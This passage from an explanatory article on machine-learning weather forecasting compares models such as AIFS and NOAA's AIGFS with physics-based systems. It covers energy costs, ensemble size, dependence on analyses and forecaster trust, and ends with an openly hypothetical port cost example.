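The typical gain of 5% is probably somewhat too high, because it covers only places where the difference was significant, and in a short record, differences enlarged by chance are more likely to be significant. The rainfall estimates also disagree. In dry areas, every model did worse than climatology when scored against CHIRPS, though GraphCast seemed to do best of the models. But CHIRPS records no rain at all where the long-term average is zero, so a model that forecasts no rain there may score too well.

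### The start of the monsoon in India

For many farmers, when the rains begin matters more than how much falls on a given day, because seed sown after a first shower can die if a dry spell follows. In the summer of 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers, up to four weeks ahead. The forecasts blended Google's hybrid model NeuralGCM and ECMWF's AIFS with historical rainfall records.

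Forecasting the start of the monsoon suits machine-learning models. The monsoon arrives when winds and moisture change across all of South Asia, and farmers deciding when to sow need a date and some idea of how certain it is. Nobody has to feed the forecast into a river model or check the rain against the winds.

### Local downpours

AIFS forecasts are too coarse to show the intense rain from a thunderstorm over a town. Suppose a storm 10 km across drops 60 mm of rain in an hour. It covers a tenth of a grid box 28 km wide, so the average for the box is 6 mm. On a map of these averages, rain that causes a flash flood in one valley looks the same as gentle rain across the whole box. AIFS also gives rain in six-hour totals, so it doesn't distinguish an hour of torrential rain from the same amount spread over six hours.

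Statistical correction can estimate the chance of heavy rain at places within a grid box, but not where in the box it will fall, because the coarse forecast is the same wherever the storm hits. For example, if past observations show that an average of 6 mm over the box usually comes from a single storm dropping 60 mm on a tenth of it, a corrected forecast can give every place in the box a 10% chance of 60 mm. To locate the rain, forecasters need models with grids of a few kilometres or less and, in the final hours before it falls, radar. They also need physically consistent fields.

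The coarse forecast is still somewhat useful the day before. A city could put its drainage crews on standby because of a 10% chance of 60 mm of rain, but it couldn't use the forecast to decide which underpass to close.

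## Running costs, dependence on physics-based systems, and trust

Learned models can produce coarse forecasts at very little cost, which is one of their main attractions for weather services. How much a service saves depends on which existing systems it can switch off and on the consequences of forecast errors that nobody notices.

### The cost of one forecast

An early version of AIFS took about two and a half minutes to make a ten-day forecast on one graphics processor (GPU), including reading and writing the data, according to Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) in *AIFS*. A ten-day HRES forecast takes about 30 minutes on 128 supercomputer nodes, according to an ECMWF figure repeated in *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026). That is 64 node-hours against 0.04 GPU-hours, a ratio of about 1,500. A node and a GPU don't draw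 the same power, but the ratio is close to ECMWF's (2025) claim that AIFS ENS uses about 1,000 times less energy than the physics-based system. ECMWF also says AIFS ENS is over ten times faster.

NOAA launched its own systems on 17 December 2025, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). AIGFS is a version of GraphCast that NOAA fine-tuned partly on its own analyses. AIGEFS is a 31-member ensemble of such models, and HGEFS combines it with the 31 members of NOAA's physics-based ensemble, GEFS. Wang, Cui and colleagues report in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (2025) that a 16-day AIGFS forecast needs about 0.3% of the computing of NOAA's physics-based GFS and runs four times faster. But an AIGEFS forecast needs about 9% of the computing of a GEFS forecast at the same resolution.

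The difference in grid spacing helps reconcile a saving of 11 times with one of 1,000 times. AIFS has a grid spacing of 31 km and the IFS one of 9 km. If doubling the resolution takes eight times the computing, a physics-based model at 9 km needs (31/9)³, or about 41, times as much computing as one at 31 km. So roughly a factor of 40 in ECMWF's thousandfold saving comes from the coarser grid, and only about 25 from replacing the equations with a network. (This ignores the vertical levels, of which AIFS has 14 and the IFS 137.) Users who get an equally good temperature forecast from the coarser model benefit from the full thousandfold saving, but AIFS can't supply detail at 9 km to those who need it.

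Most of these numbers are estimates. Colfescu, Bracco and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Aware Earth System Science*, found no published measurement of the energy used per forecast by any of the learned weather models they assessed. The most useful estimate comes from *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026), which reports 1,120 fifteen-day forecasts run with AIFS ENS on a Swiss supercomputer. It estimates that they used 87.8 kWh and cost 52.70 Swiss francs in total, or about 0.08 kWh and 5 centimes per forecast. It calculates energy from machine time at a fixed rate rather than metering it. The network ran for 75 seconds per forecast, about a third of the machine time. Fetching data, loading the model and writing the results took the rest.

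At that rate, a 51-member ensemble uses 4 kWh, and four ensembles a day use 16 kWh. But such estimates can differ widely. For GraphCast, the Swiss figures imply nearly 40 times as much energy per forecast day as the estimate by Colfescu and colleagues, who based theirs on the published run time and hardware and describe it as accurate to an order of magnitude.

### What the saving leaves out

Energy figures for running the models leave out training, which Colfescu and colleagues estimate took about 2,900 kWh for GraphCast and 62,000 kWh for Pangu-Weather. If each model then made four forecasts a day for a year, training would account for over 99% of its total energy use.

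Running a learned model takes so little energy that almost any training run would use far more. AIFS ENS took around 20,000 GPU-hours to train. At the Swiss machine's rate of about 1.2 kWh per GPU-hour, that is 24,000 kWh, or enough for four years of daily forecasts. If ECMWF's thousandfold figure is right, the IFS ensemble uses the same amount in a day and a half. If AIFS ENS uses only 25 times less energy than the IFS ensemble, it would still save as much as its training used in about two months. Rieutord, Mignon and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from published figures in *Energy and carbon footprint considerations for data-driven weather forecasting models*. They estimate that learned models use 21 to 1,273 times less energy than a physics-based one over a year, including training. They limit their conclusion to low-resolution forecasts.

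These totals usually cover only the final training run, not the failed designs before it. They also vary widely between models. ASTRA, the learned ensemble in *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (2026), took 449 GPU-hours to train, and FourCastNet 3 took about 150 times as much, adjusted for processor type. Physics-based models also need tuning and test runs during development, so a fair comparison has to include development for both types of model or for neither.

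The ERA5 reanalysis is harder to account for. Producing it meant running a physics-based model and its data assimilation over more than 80 years of weather, and none of the comparisons above includes that work. How much of it to attribute to learned models is subjective, since climate researchers would want ERA5 anyway and dozens of models share it.

The analysis must be repeated every day. Dance (2024) describes it as a problem with tens of millions of observations and hundreds of millions of model variables, which supercomputers solve using a very large amount of energy. A service that replaced its physics-based forecast with a learned one would still have to run this analysis or depend on a service that does.

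Ending every operational physics-based forecast at ECMWF would free less than a quarter of its computing. ECMWF (2022) allocated 25% to operations, which include the analysis, 50% to research and 25% to its member states. The centre's supercomputer contract was worth over 80 million euros, according to ECMWF's *Supercomputer facility*, and it upgrades the system every four or five years. A quarter of the contract, spread over that period, is 4 to 5 million euros a year, plus electricity. Training learned models also adds demand. It already took up most of the supercomputer's small GPU section when ECMWF (2024) asked manufacturers about its next system, and ECMWF expected that use to grow.

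Statistical correction needs an archive of past forecasts from the same version of the model. Low energy use makes this archive easier to produce. Running ten AIFS ENS members for every day of the past 20 years would take about 5,700 kWh, roughly what the operational ensemble uses in a year. The problem, as with ECMWF's hybrid, is that the model was trained on most of those years, so a correction fitted to the archive may be too weak.

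Producing forecasts more cheaply does not by itself make them cheaper to check, because people still have to look at the maps. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-60* (2026) records that NOAA opened public verification pages for its three new systems on 17 June 2026, six months after launch.

### Larger ensembles

A forecasting service can use the computing power it saves to run more ensemble members. Lang and Magnusson note that AIFS ENS can produce any number of members, because each new random seed gives another forecast. *Diffusion-LAM* (2025) points out that energy use may not fall at all if services do this.

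Extra members improve the average score less than one might expect. If an ensemble is perfectly calibrated, its expected CRPS depends on the number of members *M* as

$$\mathrm{CRPS}_M=\mathrm{CRPS}_\infty\left(1+\frac{1}{M}\right).$$

Increasing the ensemble from 10 members to 50 improves the score by 7%, but increasing it from 50 to 1,000 improves the score by less than 2% and takes 20 times the computing.

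Larger ensembles are useful for forecasting rare events. If an event has a 1% chance, the probability estimated from 50 members has a typical error of 1.4 percentage points, so the estimate is nearly useless. With 1,000 members, the error falls to 0.3 points. A dam operator who acts at a 1% risk needs that precision, unlike a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella.

NVIDIA's *A Change in the Weather* reports that a dozen of 1,000 FourCastNet members predicted a heatwave in Algeria three weeks ahead, while 50-member physics-based ensembles missed it. This single success is weak evidence that FourCastNet was the better model. A dozen in 1,000 is a probability of 1.2%, and a 50-member ensemble that gave the heatwave the same probability would have no member showing it 55% of the time. If such heat occurs there in 1% of years anyway, 1.2% was barely above the usual chance and gave little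 warning.

New members also have to differ realistically. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* tests a way to turn a single-forecast model into an ensemble without retraining, by slightly altering the network's weights for each member. Ten days ahead, an AIFS Single ensemble made this way had a CRPS 22% better than climatology's, against 26% for AIFS ENS. But each member keeps its altered weights for the whole forecast, so its values tend to drift in the same direction across the entire map. The spread of the members' map-wide averages was about 2.5 times too large, a fault that barely affects point-by-point scores. An estimate of total heating demand across a continent could therefore have far too wide a range.

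### Access for poorer weather services

Few countries can afford a global physics-based ensemble, but many could afford to run a learned one. ICPAC's *ECMWF AIFS Ensemble Forecasting with GPU Cloud Computing* (2025) describes how the East African climate centre runs 50 members of AIFS ENS on rented GPUs. To limit rental costs, the centre uses the GPUs only to run the forecasts and upload the output, then shuts them down. Ordinary processors do the rest, including downloading and preparing ECMWF's open data. ICPAC's forecasts extend to 33 days, over twice the range of ECMWF's own AIFS ENS forecasts.

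Renting hardware may not be necessary, because ASTRA produces one ensemble member of 60 forecast steps in 41 seconds on a consumer graphics card, or 50 members in about 34 minutes. A small service could also choose its own starting times, forecast range and output instead of using what a foreign centre publishes.

Low computing costs make a weather service less dependent on other organisations' supercomputers for the forecast. It still depends on them just as much for the analysis, the starting state of the forecast, which it can't easily produce itself. It also needs local observations to correct the forecasts, and these are scarce in many of the countries that would gain most.

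### Dependence on physics-based analyses

Like AIFS, NOAA's learned models depend on physics-based analyses for both training and daily use. AIGEFS starts from the same perturbed states as GEFS. Daryl Kleist, deputy director of NOAA's Environmental Modeling Center, said in a report by TechSpot that much of the new models' gain in skill came from training on analysis data, most of it produced by the older physics-based systems.

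A change to the analysis can therefore make a learned forecast worse, as the 2026 IFS upgrade did with the first version of AIFS. ECMWF had to upgrade both systems on the same day, 12 May 2026. It could retrain AIFS in advance because it had experimental analyses from the new IFS for mid-May to September 2024 and for December 2024. Even so, Clare and colleagues report slightly worse temperature forecasts in the Arctic, probably because the retraining included so little winter data.

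Anyone outside ECMWF who kept running the first version on the new analyses would have had no such preparation. The program would have run normally and produced plausible maps with larger errors. This seems to be the most underrated risk of cheap access, because the people most likely to run an old copy are those with the fewest staff to check it. (On the same day, ECMWF stopped its experimental runs of Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather.)

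The learned and physics-based forecasts therefore also share errors. If the analysis misplaces a developing storm over the Atlantic, both the IFS and AIFS start with the storm in the wrong place, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

Models that forecast directly from observations could remove this problem. Aardvark Weather, described in *Nature* in March 2025, uses a tenth of the data that conventional systems use and runs on a desktop computer, according to Live Science's *New AI is better at weather prediction than supercomputers*. Clare (2026) explains in *Data-driven weather forecasting* that ECMWF's prototype AI-DOP can learn from observations at arbitrary locations, such as weather stations, and still forecast on an ordinary grid.

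By late 2026 this work had not changed how the big centres operate. The learned global systems in service at ECMWF and NOAA all start from physics-based analyses, and Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 3 still needs fields from HRES. Forecasting without an analysis is difficult because the model must itself infer current conditions, such as the wind over an empty stretch of ocean, from nearby satellite measurements.

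A model like AI-DOP could be useful before it is as good as AIFS. Adding a weaker forecast to a blend improves the blend if its errors differ enough from those of the other forecasts, and a model with its own starting state should make more independent errors than one that starts from the IFS analysis. Nobody seems to have measured how much more independent those errors are. That measurement would be a better test of AI-DOP's near-term value than its average score.

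### Running both systems side by side

ECMWF ran an experimental version of AIFS from October 2023, over a year before AIFS Single became operational, and has kept the IFS running throughout. Florian Pappenberger, then ECMWF's director of forecasts, described the two systems as complementary and said users decide which suits their needs. Erica Grow Cei of the US National Weather Service likewise said that NOAA's learned models supplement the existing ones and aren't meant to replace them.

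Running a learned ensemble alongside a physics-based one doesn't save energy. If ECMWF's figure is right, the learned ensemble adds about 0.1% to the energy the physics-based one uses, and it gives users a second forecast. That is well worth the extra energy, but most press releases emphasise energy savings instead. Hybrids that nudge a physics-based run towards a learned one don't save energy either, because they need both runs.

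NOAA's HGEFS combines machine-learning and physics-based forecasts in one product. NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* describes a 62-member ensemble that runs four times a day and forecasts up to ten days ahead, and reports that it consistently outperforms both of its halves. Wang and colleagues at NOAA found the same for upper-air fields, temperature near the ground and wind, using the CRPS, the error of the ensemble mean and the match between spread and error. HGEFS also improved forecasts of hurricane tracks, but it forecast intensity worse than GEFS alone.

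The larger ensemble size explains little of the gain, because by the formula above, going from 31 to 62 members improves a calibrated ensemble's CRPS by only 1.6%. Any further gain must come from combining two models that make different errors even though they start from the same states.

The mixture has an advantage over averaging for people who need consistent fields. Every member is still a complete forecast from one model, so a river modeller can use the 31 physics-based members and ignore the rest. The intensity result shows the drawback. If half the members make hurricanes too weak, the combined probability of destructive winds will be too low.

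NOAA's documents differ on how good AIGEFS, the learned half, is. In October 2025 Wang and colleagues called it comparable to GEFS, while the verification page says it extends useful forecasts by a day. NOAA has also changed AIGFS since launch. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-68* (2026) describes an upgrade on 27 July 2026 that replaced the ordinary squared error with a loss based on waves of different lengths, and scored wind speed and direction instead of wind components. FastNet's developers had tried similar changes. The notice says that the AIGFS changes, together with more training on NOAA's analyses, reduced blurring and improved forecasts of rain and hurricane intensity.

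Both centres rely on people to catch errors that the scores don't reflect. ECMWF's lists of known faults help. For example, a forecaster who has read that AIFS ENS produces false traces of desert rain can ignore them. ECMWF's evaluation team notes in a presentation that fixing such faults takes different strategies in a learned model than in a physics-based one. To use this kind of discretion, forecasters need something to compare the forecast with, which is another reason to keep the physics-based run.

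### What forecasters base their trust on

According to ECMWF's *Adoption of ethical principles for machine learning in the meteorological domain*, decision makers' trust depends on both forecast quality and whether the forecast fits the values and regulations of the decision process. A civil protection agency that orders an evacuation may have to justify it at an inquiry, and citing a neural network's output is a poor justification even if the network is usually right. The forecasters in Martin and Lin's interview study cared about physical plausibility, and better benchmark results didn't satisfy that concern.

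This is evidence about what people say they want. It doesn't show how track record, explanation and physical plausibility each affect what forecasters do. An experiment could measure these effects by giving forecasters the same guidance with different information attached and recording when they depart from it.

Each of the three has weaknesses if relied on alone. A track record can be no longer than the life of the model version it covers, which was ten months for the first AIFS ENS and seven for the first AIGFS. An explanation can come too late, as when ECMWF found out why AIFS was producing rain over the Fens only after it had appeared in forecasts. Checking for physical plausibility works well for catching rain without cloud, but it would also lead a forecaster to reject AIFS temperatures that disagree with the air above, and those are often more accurate than the IFS's.

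### When an undetected fault costs more than it saves

In this example, a port stops its cranes when the forecast shows a gale. Stopping costs €10,000, and a gale that catches the cranes working costs €100,000. The port has 20 gales a year. All the numbers are invented, including those in the table. There, the fault makes the learned model miss three more gales a year, perhaps because its winds are too weak in one type of storm.

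| Forecast the port follows | Gales caught | Gales missed | False alarms | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 15 | 5 | 15 | €800,000 |
| Learned, no fault | 16 | 4 | 12 | €680,000 |
| Learned, with the fault | 13 | 7 | 12 | €950,000 |
| Either one, no fault | 18 | 2 | 22 | €600,000 |
| Either one, with the fault | 17 | 3 | 22 | €690,000 |

Without the fault, switching to the learned forecast saves the port €120,000 a year. Each extra missed gale costs €90,000, which is the damage minus the cost of stopping the cranes. Switching therefore loses money if the fault causes more than about 1.3 extra misses a year. The port should still switch if it thinks the chance of a fault of the size in the table is below 44%.

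The weather service's saving is small by comparison. If the IFS ensemble uses 1,000 times the 16 kWh a day estimated for AIFS ENS, dropping it would save 5.8 million kWh a year, or about €1.2 million at an assumed 20 cents per kWh. Hardware savings would be additional. With the fault, each port that switched is €150,000 a year worse off than with the physics-based forecast, so losses at eight such ports would cancel the electricity saving.

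Stopping the cranes when either forecast predicts a gale is the cheapest policy in the table. It also reduces the damage caused by the fault from €270,000 to €90,000, because the physics-based model predicts two of the three gales that the faulty one misses. The policy works because stopping is cheap. If stopping cost €50,000, the policy would cost €2.2 million a year, compared with €1.8 million for using the learned forecast alone and €2 million for never stopping.

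Rare disasters change the result much more than ordinary gales do. Suppose an exceptional storm would do €3 million of damage to unprotected cranes. Switching to the learned model would then lose the port its annual saving of €120,000 if it added more than 4 percentage points to the yearly chance of missing such a storm. To be 95% sure from experience alone that the chance of a miss is below 4% per year, the port would need more than 70 years without one, and no version of a learned model has yet lasted two years. Testing the current version on past storms would shorten the wait, provided the developers kept those storms out of its training data.
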